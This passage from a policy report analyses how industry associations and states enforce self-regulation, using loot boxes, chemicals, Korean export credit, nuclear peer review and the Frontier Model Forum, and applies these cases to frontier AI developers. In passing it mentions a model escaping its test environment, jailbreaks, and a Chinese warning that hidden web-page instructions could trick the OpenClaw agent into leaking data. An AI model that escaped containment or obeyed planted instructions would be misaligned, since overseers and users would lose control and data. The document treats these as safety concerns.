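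The domestic record was weaker than the disclosures suggested. In January 2024 Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined Nexon, one of the association's most important members, a record 11.64 billion won (about 9 million dollars). Vixio's *South Korean Reforms Impose Loot Box Transparency, Refunds* explains that Nexon had offered items that players had almost no chance of winning. The commission's investigation took three years. Checking that a game displays its odds is much easier than checking that those odds are true, which requires the company's internal data or a huge number of purchases.

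GSOK wanted to keep the voluntary system. Asia Business Daily's *Korea Game Policy Self-Regulation Organization "Probability-Based Items Should Be Self-Regulated"* reports that GSOK opposed stricter regulation in December 2022, when a parliamentary subcommittee was about to review five bills on the subject. But since 22 March 2024, the law has required both domestic and foreign companies to disclose the odds.

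Compliance is still far from complete. In the first few months, the state's game rating committee monitored 1,255 cases and found 266 games that broke the rules, or about 21 per cent, according to WN Hub's *South Korea found 266 games violating loot box probability rules since March* (2024). In *Better than Industry Self-Regulation*, Xiao and Park examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Korea. Ninety contained paid loot boxes, and 76 of these (84.4 per cent) disclosed the odds.

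These figures don't prove that the law raised the rate of disclosure, because GSOK may have monitored a different set of games. Enforcement after a breach has improved more clearly. Xiao and Park report that regulators process players' complaints and have fined several companies for publishing false or misleading odds. The state has also made foreign companies easier to reach. Since 23 October 2025, large overseas providers with no Korean address have had to appoint an agent in the country, according to Chambers and Partners' *Gaming Law 2025* (2025).

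President Lee Jae-myung thinks the legal penalties are still too weak. KoreaGameDesk quotes him stating the compliance condition: "Companies violate because the expected profit exceeds the penalty." Inven Global's *Loot Box Crackdown?* describes a bill that would add a surcharge of up to 3 per cent of revenue or up to 1 billion won. If the threat of prosecution has not deterred some companies, being on GSOK's list was unlikely to deter them.

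### The Responsible Care study

In all these cases it is hard to know what the firms would have done without a pact. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) gets closer to an answer because American law requires chemical plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners belong to an association. It compares members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, using data on 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

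The programme had almost no penalties in those years. One board member described the association's approach to laggards as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but no emission limits, so each company set its own targets. Each company also assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result.

King and Lenox first had to make the plants comparable. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry that year. The measure of a plant's relative emissions was

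$$RE = E - E^{*}$$

where $E$ is what the plant emitted and $E^{*}$ is the estimate. A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its size and branch would predict. King and Lenox averaged the scores for each company, giving larger plants more weight, and tested whether members improved faster from year to year than non-members with similar characteristics.

In the main analysis, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. Members were also dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began. Some companies may have joined because membership made them look responsible, which is a danger for any association whose members can hide poor performance behind its name.

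The evidence that the programme made members worse is weaker. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the effect was no longer significant, though few firms joined or left, so the test had little data with which to detect one. They were therefore more confident that the programme had no benefit than that it did harm. Members may also have looked worse only because they reported their emissions more carefully. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before. Non-members did improve faster, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to them.

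Evidence from a longer period, up to 2001, includes better corrections for the fact that firms chose whether to join. On pollution it is worse for the programme, since members' plants released about 16 per cent more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But members had fewer accidents, with an estimated reduction of between 0.7 and 3 a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method.

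So a code without serious penalties can apparently change behaviour in some areas. The areas probably differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If this is right, an association of AI developers could do a good deal to protect its members' models from theft just by giving advice. It would have a much harder time getting members to test whether a model helps strangers make weapons, because those tests take up the developer's time and mostly protect other people.

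The chemical association eventually responded to the criticism by introducing outside verification and a system for disciplining companies that did not comply, King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He thought these changes had helped, but later evidence is less encouraging. Third-party certification became compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

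There could still be a modest benefit even though the result is not statistically significant. But the lack of a clear effect may also be because the auditors checked the wrong thing. Nash explains that under the association's earlier, optional verification, a team would confirm that a company had a plan for transport accidents without judging whether the plan worked. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by confirming that a developer has a testing policy without reading the test logs.

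### What would work on a frontier developer

An association of frontier AI developers would resemble the polysilicon producers more than the steel mills of the 1990s. It might have six or ten important members, few enough for an inspector to visit them all. But Levenstein and Suslow point out that a large firm can be hard to discipline when the rest of the industry is relatively small. If one developer has the best model and most of the customers, the others need it in the association more than it needs them.

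Expelling that developer could make the remaining members less likely to comply. In the earlier invented example, expulsion would free the strongest rival to launch, so the cost of the four-week delay for each remaining member would rise from 25 million dollars towards 40 million. The penalty needed to keep each of them honest could then double from 150 million to 300 million dollars. Both the members and the developer they are threatening to expel can work this out in advance.

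Taking a company's deposit punishes it without expelling it from the association. The deposit would have to be very large, and an independent trustee would need to hold it and decide when to take it, since competitors should not be judging each other's launches. A flat deposit of 150 million dollars would exclude small developers, so the association would probably have to set deposits in proportion to revenue. Even then, a company that expects a new model to bring in billions might decide that the launch is worth losing the deposit. It could also leave after losing the money, unless it had agreed before the first breach to pay a second deposit.

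Suspension would hurt a developer if the association gave its members something valuable, such as early warnings about attacks on their systems. But a developer without those warnings is easier to attack, which could harm its users. The association might do better to suspend the developer's vote or its seat on the committees that write standards, though a company in a hurry to launch would probably put up with that for a while.

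Naming would work better on developers that advertise their caution, because they could lose customers and staff if an inspector showed that they had skipped their tests. Developers that have never emphasised safety have less to lose, like the foreign game publishers on GSOK's list. The association would also have to be willing to embarrass its most important members, and CAICT set a discouraging precedent when it anonymised most of its coding results.

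The example of the chemical distributors suggests that it would be better to have customers impose the penalty. If banks, hospitals and cloud companies bought only models with a current certificate, a developer that failed an inspection would lose business without a vote to expel it. The largest developer would have the most sales at risk. For this to work, the certificate would have to depend on the test logs, and buyers would have to refuse an uncertified model even when it was clearly the best available, which some would not do. Customers also have no say over a model that a developer uses only internally, because they aren't buying it.

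## Penalties backed by the state

A government can put pressure on a developer even where customers can't, because every company needs something that the state controls, such as a licence to sell its product, a loan from a state bank, permission to import chips, or public contracts. If the government gives these only to firms in good standing with an association, the association can threaten much more than the loss of a deposit. In the compliance condition, this raises $b$, the benefit of good standing, and the association doesn't have to pay for it.

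The tie works only if the government is willing to withhold the licence or the loan from a firm it may need. South Korea under Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled from 1961 to 1979, is probably the best-known case of a government that was willing to do this.

### Credit for exports in Korea

Park's government got firms to commit to numerical export targets. Westphal (1990), in *Industrial Policy in an Export-Propelled Economy*, describes public quarterly targets broken down by product, market and firm. Officials negotiated these targets with the exporters and sometimes offered an extra incentive to get a firm to accept. The annual national target was the sum of the firms' own forecasts, according to K-Developedia, an online archive on Korea's development.

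The ministry followed the results closely. Officials watched for likely shortfalls from an "export situation room" next to the minister's office, and a large staff talked to the major exporters almost every day. If customs officers were holding up a firm's imported materials, the minister might step in to get them released. Once a month, ministers, bankers and successful exporters reviewed the figures at a conference chaired by Park, who missed only five between 1965 and 1979, according to *Modularization of Korea's development experience* (2014).

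Some of the rewards were automatic. Any exporter could import materials tariff-free and borrow working capital in proportion to its exports. Between 1966 and 1972, the interest rate on export loans was up to 17 percentage points below the general rate. Firms had to show that they had export business to get these loans.

Officials also used their discretion to give the best performers national awards, more credit and gentler tax inspections. Firms that made little effort knew officials could make trouble for them in other parts of their business, and Westphal writes that officials sometimes did.

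The associations played a supporting part. The World Bank noted in 1993 that the government expected both firms and industrial associations to perform in exchange for their benefits. From 1969 the traders' association had an export promotion fund, which importers had to finance through a 1 per cent levy on most imports. But the state decided who received credit, and it dealt with the larger exporters directly. Korea is therefore better evidence of what state penalties can achieve than of how well associations can use them.

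Firms had good reason to believe the threat. The state controlled the banks and decided which firms could enter an industry, and the World Bank thought this made enforcement "rather easy". Exports were also hard to fake for long, since goods passed through customs and a foreign buyer had to pay for them. The government protected new industries from imports but insisted that they sell a fast-growing share of their output at world prices, so a firm couldn't meet its target by overcharging Korean customers.

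Park had also shown that he would move against rich and powerful people. Soon after his coup, his government arrested some of the country's leading businessmen for illicit profits. It released most of them within weeks, on the understanding that they would pay their fines by investing in new factories, and it later reduced the fines for most of them. The government needed these men to invest, so it couldn't punish them all at once. But it could cut off one exporter's credit without much loss as long as others were eager to replace it.

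Exports grew from 100 million dollars a year in 1964 to 10 billion in 1977, three years ahead of the government's target. Westphal thinks the targets and penalties had a real effect on this growth, but one that is impossible to measure. Firms often exceeded their targets, and exporting was also becoming a good business for other reasons, such as the customers that Japanese trading companies brought to Korean factories.

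Complying cost firms fairly little. Westphal suggests that the targets led them to take up many barely profitable export opportunities they would otherwise have ignored. A four-week launch delay would cost an AI developer much more. Korea's monthly system also relied on a number that outsiders recorded, and safety tests have no equivalent.

The World Bank observes that the Korean government judged firms by their exports rather than their profits and gave larger firms better access to credit, which helps explain why firms borrowed so heavily and put growth ahead of almost everything else. If a government gave AI developers cheap computing power for passing a particular safety test, they might likewise work hard on that test and neglect dangers it didn't cover.

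### The Sumitomo Metals dispute

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry could withhold less from companies than Park could. In 1965 it tried to use its control over coal imports to make a steel company keep to an industry agreement, and scholars still disagree about whether it succeeded.

Demand for steel was falling early that year, and the six big producers (Yawata, Fuji, Nippon Kokan, Kawasaki, Kobe and Sumitomo Metals) discussed cutting production together. On 12 July their presidents agreed to limit output from July to September to 90 per cent of its rate between the previous October and March. Sumitomo agreed reluctantly. It had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than the others, and it wanted the limits to apply only to steel for the home market.

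The producers knew they would have trouble enforcing this. A private pact would not bind anyone and could lead to prosecution under antitrust law. The law allowed them to form an official "depression cartel", but that would not have bound them either. So they asked the ministry to endorse the plan, hoping that its authority would make everyone comply.

By November the other five had not conceded on exports, and Sumitomo announced that it would stop cooperating. The ministry told it to cut production. On 19 November the ministry's most senior civil servant, Sahashi Shigeru, announced that it would limit Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, which steelmakers need to turn ore into iron. The ministry controlled these imports under the foreign trade laws, but it had no legal authority to decide how much steel a company made. Sumitomo threatened to sue.

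In the standard account, the ministry won. Frank Upham writes in *Law and Social Change in Postwar Japan* (1987) that Sumitomo became a pariah in its industry and that its president was soon visiting the heads of the other steelmakers to promise his cooperation. According to Upham, the company got only a minor concession, a wider choice of base periods for the next year's quota. In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), Chalmers Johnson also describes Sumitomo as backing down, though he mentions that its export quota went up. Upham thought the case showed every Japanese firm that the ministry could use its power over trade to enforce unrelated instructions, and that the courts would do little to restrain it.

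*Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?* (Miwa and Ramseyer, 2002) concludes from newspapers of the time that Sumitomo won. Part of the argument concerns the company's coal stock, which was two months' supply. Sumitomo planned to produce 10 per cent more than its quota. If the ministry allowed it exactly enough coal for the quota, it would draw a tenth of a month's supply from its stock each month, and the stock would last 20 months.

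The same calculation works for harsher cuts. Let $a$ be the coal that the ministry allows, as a share of what the quota requires. Sumitomo burns 1.1 and receives $a$, so its stock lasts for

$$T = \frac{2}{1.1 - a}$$

months.

| Coal the ministry allows, as a share of what the quota requires | Months until Sumitomo's stock runs out |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 75% | 5.7 |
| 50% | 3.3 |
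| None | 1.8 |

Miwa and Ramseyer estimate that the ministry would have had to cut the allocation by a third to exhaust the stock within six months. That is correct for a company that keeps to its quota. At the output Sumitomo was planning, a cut of about a quarter would have been enough, so the company was somewhat more vulnerable than their estimate suggests. But Sumitomo also said it could import pig iron, which it would otherwise have made with the coal, and pig iron imports were unrestricted.

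The ministry never went that far. It gave Sumitomo all the coal it needed for its quota but apparently none for the extra steel, which may be why some accounts say it restricted the company's coal. Sumitomo had two months' supply in stock, so this would barely have affected it.

The settlement also favoured Sumitomo. From October to December 1965 the company exceeded its quota by 88,000 tons, of which it exported 55,000. In January the industry agreed to exempt the exported steel, as Sumitomo had wanted all along, and deducted only the remaining 33,000 tons from the company's next quota.

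Sumitomo defied the cartel again the following summer. Demand had recovered, and the company wanted the limits abolished. On 25 August 1966 the newspaper Nikkei quoted Sumitomo's president as saying the company would not comply even if the industry extended the limits into October. The ministry ended them a few days later, a month before they were due to expire.

Miwa and Ramseyer have the better evidence on the dispute itself. The ministry never cut off the coal, but that proves little, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. The settlement terms are better evidence, because a company that had surrendered would not have got its main demand. But Upham and Johnson are right that Sumitomo went back to the cartel. It had never objected to limits on domestic sales, and it gave up its excess under those limits ton for ton. The second refusal is weaker evidence than it looks,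 because demand was rising and the cartel might have ended soon anyway.

Miwa and Ramseyer also conclude that Japanese bureaucrats never had an industrial policy to enforce, but one dispute can't support so broad a claim. Sumitomo was a large company with good lawyers and plenty of coal. A smaller firm with two weeks' supply might have given in after a phone call, and the newspapers would not have reported it. By 1965 the ministry had also lost much of its hold over imports. The share of imports free of restrictions, by volume, rose from 44 per cent in 1960 to 92 per cent in 1963.

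Still, the ministry's control was imperfect even at its strongest. In the 1950s it allocated foreign currency for raw cotton to spinning companies based on their number of registered spindles. Hundreds of small firms bought cotton from other companies and spun it on unregistered spindles. By 1961 these unauthorized firms produced almost 15 per cent of the industry's output.

The law also limited what the ministry could do. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that the ministry had acted illegally when it refused a permit to export industrial equipment for trade fairs in China. The equipment was on a list of goods that the United States and its allies had agreed not to sell to communist countries, but the court held that the trade law allowed the ministry to consider only direct economic effects. The courts later convicted the mayor of Musashino, a Tokyo suburb, for refusing water to a developer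 who would not contribute to local schools. The ministry's backing did not protect firms either, and courts convicted oil companies over a cartel it had supervised.

A ministry that held up an AI developer's import licence because the developer had skimped on safety tests could therefore lose in court, unless the law made the licence depend on the tests. Cutting off new chips would also punish a developer even more slowly than cutting off coal would have punished Sumitomo. Sumitomo's coal stock would eventually have run out, but installed chips go on working for years.

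### Crypto exchanges in Japan

Japan has since tried to write the tie into law. In January 2018 thieves stole about 58 billion yen worth of customers' cryptocurrency from the exchange Coincheck. A few months later the industry set up what is now called the Japan Virtual and Crypto Assets Exchange Association. In October 2018 the Financial Services Agency, which regulates banks and exchanges, recognised it as the industry's self-regulatory body.

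An exchange must register with the agency to do business. Since 2020 the agency has been able to refuse a company that neither belongs to the association nor has equivalent rules of its own. This deals with the main weakness of expulsion as a penalty, because an expelled exchange would have to keep following much the same rules or risk losing its registration.

The association writes these rules, checks whether members follow them and can discipline those that don't. According to CryptoSlate's *Japan's crypto self-regulatory system reportedly falling apart*, the government gave the association the power to penalise exchanges. Formally, this resembles the associations Streeck and Schmitter described, which borrow the state's authority.

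The regulator gave the association an "extremely stern warning" at two meetings in 2021, according to minutes that the Financial Times obtained and CoinDesk (2022) summarised. It complained that the association's rules against money laundering were late and that it didn't know how the association was making decisions. The registration requirement did not help with the delay, because an exchange can't break a rule that the association hasn't written.

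The complaints persist. In February 2026 the Financial Services Agency (2026) outlined a stricter regime for crypto-assets. It still listed the association as the self-regulatory body, but added that "substantial enhancement of organizational frameworks is necessary". Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) reports a proposal to turn some of the association's rules into law. If that happens, part of the association's role will have been to draft and test rules before the state adopted them.

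Legal backing thus gave the association power over its members but did not make it fast or well run. An AI association would need to be faster, because if it took three years to agree on how to test AI agents, its members would have released several generations of agents by then.

### What the Chinese government can withhold

China's government can stop an AI company from launching a product. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. If a company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the violation, regulators can order it to suspend the service. In practice, the filing works much like a licence. But the requirement doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad.

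Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata. The labelling rules set no fines, so regulators punish breaches under existing laws. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees, which are optional in Korea. The committees review AI projects before they go ahead.

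Governments could also reward or punish developers through access to public computing power. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026), which draws on conversations at China's main AI conference, reports that local governments offer AI companies office space, limited computing power and access to city leaders. A city could in principle withdraw these from a developer that skipped its safety tests, but it would be reluctant to, because the central government judges local leaders by jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. Local governments had similar reasons for tolerating steel mills that broke their price pacts.

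The most advanced developers would not lose much anyway, because, Graylin reports, they still train their best models largely on foreign chips, which they use through partners outside China. This could change as Chinese chips improve. Triolo expects the government to help decide how the country's chip designers share its advanced manufacturing capacity. If developers come to depend on those chips, officials will have something like the Japanese ministry's control over coking coal.

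Losing public contracts looks like a weak threat for a similar reason. Chatbots and other text services earn little in China, according to Graylin, and Chinese developers get a growing share of their revenue abroad. Such a company can survive losing a few government customers. It would suffer more if it needed permission to sell its models overseas. In July 2026, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing their models.

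How much these powers improve safety depends on what officials use them for. Graylin found that regulators were concerned mainly with political content and information security, and much less with catastrophic misuse or loss of human control. Chinese developers mostly treated safety as compliance with government rules. A company could therefore be in good standing with the Cyberspace Administration without ever testing whether its model helps people make weapons.

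### How companies reacted to the rules on human-like AI

China's rules for chatbots that act as friends or partners are the clearest recent example of what binding AI regulation can do there. Five agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) explains that the rules apply to services offering "continuous emotional interaction". Companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and need a parent's consent for users under 14. If a user seems at risk of suicide, the company must take steps to help and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

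Before the deadline, the largest companies (ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent) shut down the features that let users create chatbots with their own personalities, according to *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. ByteDance's platform alone had hosted more than 8 million of these chatbots by May 2024. The Shanghai branch of the Cyberspace Administration closed another 14,000.

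The change may not be permanent. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a lawyer's account of the new rules, Li (2026) says that some major platforms had suspended their role-play features pending further review. She attributes this to the long list of duties, which includes risk assessments, ethics reviews, content monitoring and plans for responding to security incidents. A platform whose chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users must also submit a security assessment to its local regulator.

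This was a strong reaction, given that the rules don't ban companion chatbots for adults. The companies probably found it easier to remove the feature than to answer for millions of characters their users had invented. All three had signed the AIIA's safety commitments, but those carry no penalty, so they could not have forced a similar decision.

But the companies may not have given up much. If text services earn little in China, closing a chatbot feature loses little revenue and avoids trouble with regulators. The same companies might resist a four-week delay to their best model much more strongly. The regulators had also made concessions. The December 2025 draft covered human-like AI more broadly and required a person to take over the conversation when a user was in danger. The final version dropped that requirement, which Concordia AI thinks would have been hard to meet at scale.

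The withdrawal also shows a drawback of relying on heavy penalties. Some adults lost chatbots that they liked and that the law still allowed. A company that removes a product doesn't have to learn how to make it safe, and if it later brings the product back, it may know little more than before about which conversations do harm.

### Where an association could still help

The AIIA's commitments do not make a company's filing, access to computing power or public contracts depend on keeping its promises. The rules on human-like AI apply to a platform whether or not it signed the commitments. A city or a state-owned bank could still ask bidders for a signature or a CAICT certificate, and outsiders might not hear about it. But a signature would be a poor condition for a contract unless somebody also checked the tests.

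If the state can punish a company directly, it doesn't need an association to pass on the punishment. It may still need developers' expertise to decide what the rules should require, and the AIIA's early recommendations were incorporated into regulation. But in China, the ministry can get much of this expertise from CAICT, which plans to help write the standards for the new ethics reviews and has said it may set up a centre to conduct the reviews. Governments without such an institute have more to gain from an association.

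An association could be most useful in finding breaches. Suppose the model in the earlier example earns its developer 10 million dollars a week, and the regulator can suspend it. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty has to be 300 million dollars, so the suspension would have to last 30 weeks. Few governments would do that to one of their leading AI companies, and the company knows it. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to one in two, the necessary penalty falls to 60 million dollars, which is a six-week suspension, and the company might believe the government would impose that.

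The inspectors would need a legal right to see the test logs and the model before release. Chinese institutions may have the technical skill for this but not the authority. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, is very good at evaluating advanced models, but Triolo found little public evidence that it can require Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek to show it their models before launch. The laboratory also develops its own models, so those companies would have reason to object if it had that power. An association's inspectors would need to be independent of any member that stood to gain from a rival's delay. The regulator, whose orders a company can challenge in court, would have to decide whether to suspend a model.

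## Sharing safety information among competitors

A developer's staff already know about failures that an inspector would have to discover, such as stopping tests after three days. If members reported their failures to the association, it would need fewer inspectors, and other members could avoid the same mistakes. How much members share depends on the kind of information.

Test methods are the easiest safety information for competitors to share. A developer with a good test for whether a model helps people make a pathogen loses little by showing it to rivals, because few customers choose a chatbot for its biosecurity tests. The developer may even gain if the whole industry adopts its method, since it can already run the test.

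Vulnerabilities and near misses are harder to share. Suppose a developer finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets its model to ignore its safeguards. The same prompt may work on other companies' models, so warning them helps protect their users, and the developer can hope for warnings in return. But the warning also reveals a weakness in the developer's own model. Reporting a near miss, such as a model escaping its test environment without doing damage, is also embarrassing, and outsiders might never have heard of it otherwise.

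Companies have the least reason to hand over evidence of their own breaches, because they risk a penalty, a lawsuit and bad publicity. If $S_c$ is the penalty after a confession, a company that cares only about money will confess when

$$S_c < qS$$

With a one-in-ten chance of detection and the 300-million-dollar penalty from the earlier example, the expected penalty for staying silent, $qS$, is 30 million dollars. Halving the penalty for companies that confess would not persuade them to do so, because 150 million is still more than 30 million. Reducing it to 29 million would make confession worthwhile and deter breaches almost as well as before, since a company that committed one would still expect to lose about 30 million. But if nobody else could detect the breach, $q$ would be zero, and even a small penalty for confessing would keep the company quiet.

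Companies will also consider who runs the secretariat. If it reports to a ministry, a near miss they describe to colleagues may soon lead to an official inquiry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that if sharing triggers a duty to report to the government, "organizations will rationally limit what they share". The Forum's members are developers with an interest in fewer such duties, but the argument is sound. Companies might share test methods more freely with a state secretariat, because they hope to influence the rules.

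### How American nuclear plants share

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses the plants.

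INPO reviews each plant about every two years, alternating between full reviews by 18 to 25 experts and visits by smaller teams. Many of the reviewers work for other nuclear companies. They watch the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies, give the plant a score from 1 to 5 and present the results to the company's chief executive.

The chief executive may then have to explain a poor review to his peers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes a compulsory meeting about the reviews, where executives with poorly performing plants had to say what was wrong and what they planned to do about it. INPO also sends its reports to the industry's collective insurer, and the results affect members' premiums, so a bad review can cost a company money even without a fine from INPO.

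The public doesn't see the reports. Members may not use INPO's information to gain a competitive advantage, and they are supposed to keep its documents out of lawsuits. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed confidentiality among the ways it holds members to account, along with tough language, grades and insurance rates. Confidentiality can help because reviewers can be blunter in a report that the public won't see.

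Companies also report events at their plants to INPO, within six business days for the most urgent and 90 days for routine ones. INPO analyses these events and sends lessons to all members. Members must act on the recommendations in its most serious notices, and reviewers check on site that they have.

INPO handles breaches of the law differently. If it learns that a company has broken federal rules, it tells the company's managers so that they can report the breach themselves. If they don't, INPO has to make sure the NRC finds out. The NRC receives some of INPO's performance data and can observe reviews if the company agrees, but it also has its own inspectors.

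INPO reports that unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer and that far fewer plants receive low scores. It can't take all the credit, because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout. The improvement has also been uneven. Emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO says the industry is struggling to halve the number of serious events from its 2021 level.

Frontier AI developers could easily afford an organization like INPO, which has about 375 staff, including those on loan from members, and a budget of about $110 million, or $5 million for each of its 22 members. Competition is the bigger obstacle. A utility gains little commercially from learning that another company's pump failed, but an AI developer might learn from a rival's safety report how to build a more capable model. Nuclear companies also know that one accident can turn the public against all of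 them, while AI developers so far have less reason to believe this about their own industry.

### Japan, from Tokaimura to Hamaoka

In September 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured too much uranium solution into a tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction, and two of them died. The industry responded by creating the Nuclear Safety Network, which organised peer reviews and shared safety information. In 2005 the network became part of the new Japan Nuclear Technology Institute, which also analysed reports of events at plants. World Nuclear News' *Japanese industry bolsters nuclear safety cooperation* (2012) traces this history up to November 2012, when the industry reorganised the institute as the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI), modelled on INPO.

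The earlier bodies already had peer reviews and event reports before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. We can infer what they lacked from what JANSI promised to do differently. JANSI (2013) promised to make technical judgments independently of the plants' operators and to bring all their chief executives together about four times a year. *JANSIにおける原子力の自主的安全性向上に向けた取組みについて* (藤江, 2015) adds that JANSI was to have free access to the operators' information, control over its own staff and budget, and the authority to recommend that a plant shut down. The regulator backing the earlier bodies was also weak. APLN's *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima* (2020) reports that a parliamentary inquiry described it as captured by the utilities.

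JANSI planned to grade plants from A to E and send the grades to Japan's nuclear insurance pool, which would consider them when setting premiums. The grades covered only operating plants, so the timetable depended on how quickly reactors restarted after Fukushima. By 2022 JANSI had carried out 25 peer reviews and was presenting its grades to the assembled chief executives. In *Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI)*, JANSI's chairman, Webster (2022), describes the incentive as one of "honor and shame" and does not mention insurance. He thought that senior managers understood JANSI well, but plant staff less so.

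Kingo Hayashi of Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka nuclear plant, was one of the chief executives on JANSI's board that year. In September 2026 he announced his resignation after an outside panel found that the company had given the regulator manipulated earthquake data for years (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors*).

The company had told the regulator that it simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and chose the one closest to the average. In fact, its employees chose the wave they wanted, then picked 19 others that made it look average. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), the panel found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that workers felt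 pressure from senior management. An AI developer could similarly run a safety test many times and submit only the runs that made a good result look typical.

Chubu's employees hid the data manipulation for years, even though the company had a seat on the board of JANSI, an association designed for frank discussion of safety. This doesn't show that JANSI's reviews are poor. Hamaoka's reactors have been shut down since 2011, and JANSI may never have examined the applications to the regulator that contained the false data. Hayashi may not have known about the manipulation.

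### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

AI developers' closest equivalent to these bodies is the Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members, now Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting a model's training data
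- threats, such as the methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

None of these covers a member's failure to keep its own safety promises. A member could tell the others that its model has a dangerous ability without saying that it skipped the test that should have revealed the ability.

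Forum members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to build better safeguards or design new tests. The Forum also set up legal safeguards to protect intellectual property and avoid antitrust violations. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government.

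Members seem to use the agreement. While preparing it, the Forum arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. By February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the shared material to develop datasets for testing how models respond to prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses.

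The Forum says this led to concrete improvements, but it doesn't say how many reports members filed or which companies filed them. One member could be providing nearly all of them. The agreement isn't public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it.

Companies have an especially strong motive to share information when they have a common opponent. An article titled *Frontier Model Forum* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Meserole presents distillation as a safety problem because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. That is a fair point, but these companies would want to prevent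 copying even if the copies were safe.

### Channels in China

China's industry alliance and standards bodies work mainly on test methods and good practice. In March 2026 TC260, the main committee for AI safety standards, set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its priorities for the year include agents and safeguards. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China also reports that in February CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, though the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. CAICT usually withholds the names of the models it tests. This hinders punishment more than learning, because a developer can learn from a jailbreak without knowing whose model it worked on.

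Cybersecurity agencies circulate warnings about vulnerabilities. When the open-source agent OpenClaw became popular in China in early 2026, the industry ministry used its vulnerability database to warn about risky versions on 5 February. In mid-March the national emergency response team, CNCERT, warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose title plays on OpenClaw's lobster mascot. The AIIA collected good practices from cloud providers and tested their security. These bodies responded quickly, but none of them had to report a failure of its own.

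Chinese developers have some reporting duties. The rules on generative AI require providers to remove any illegal content they discover and report it to the authorities. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. Neither duty clearly covers a developer that discovers a dangerous ability during testing, before anyone has used it to do harm.

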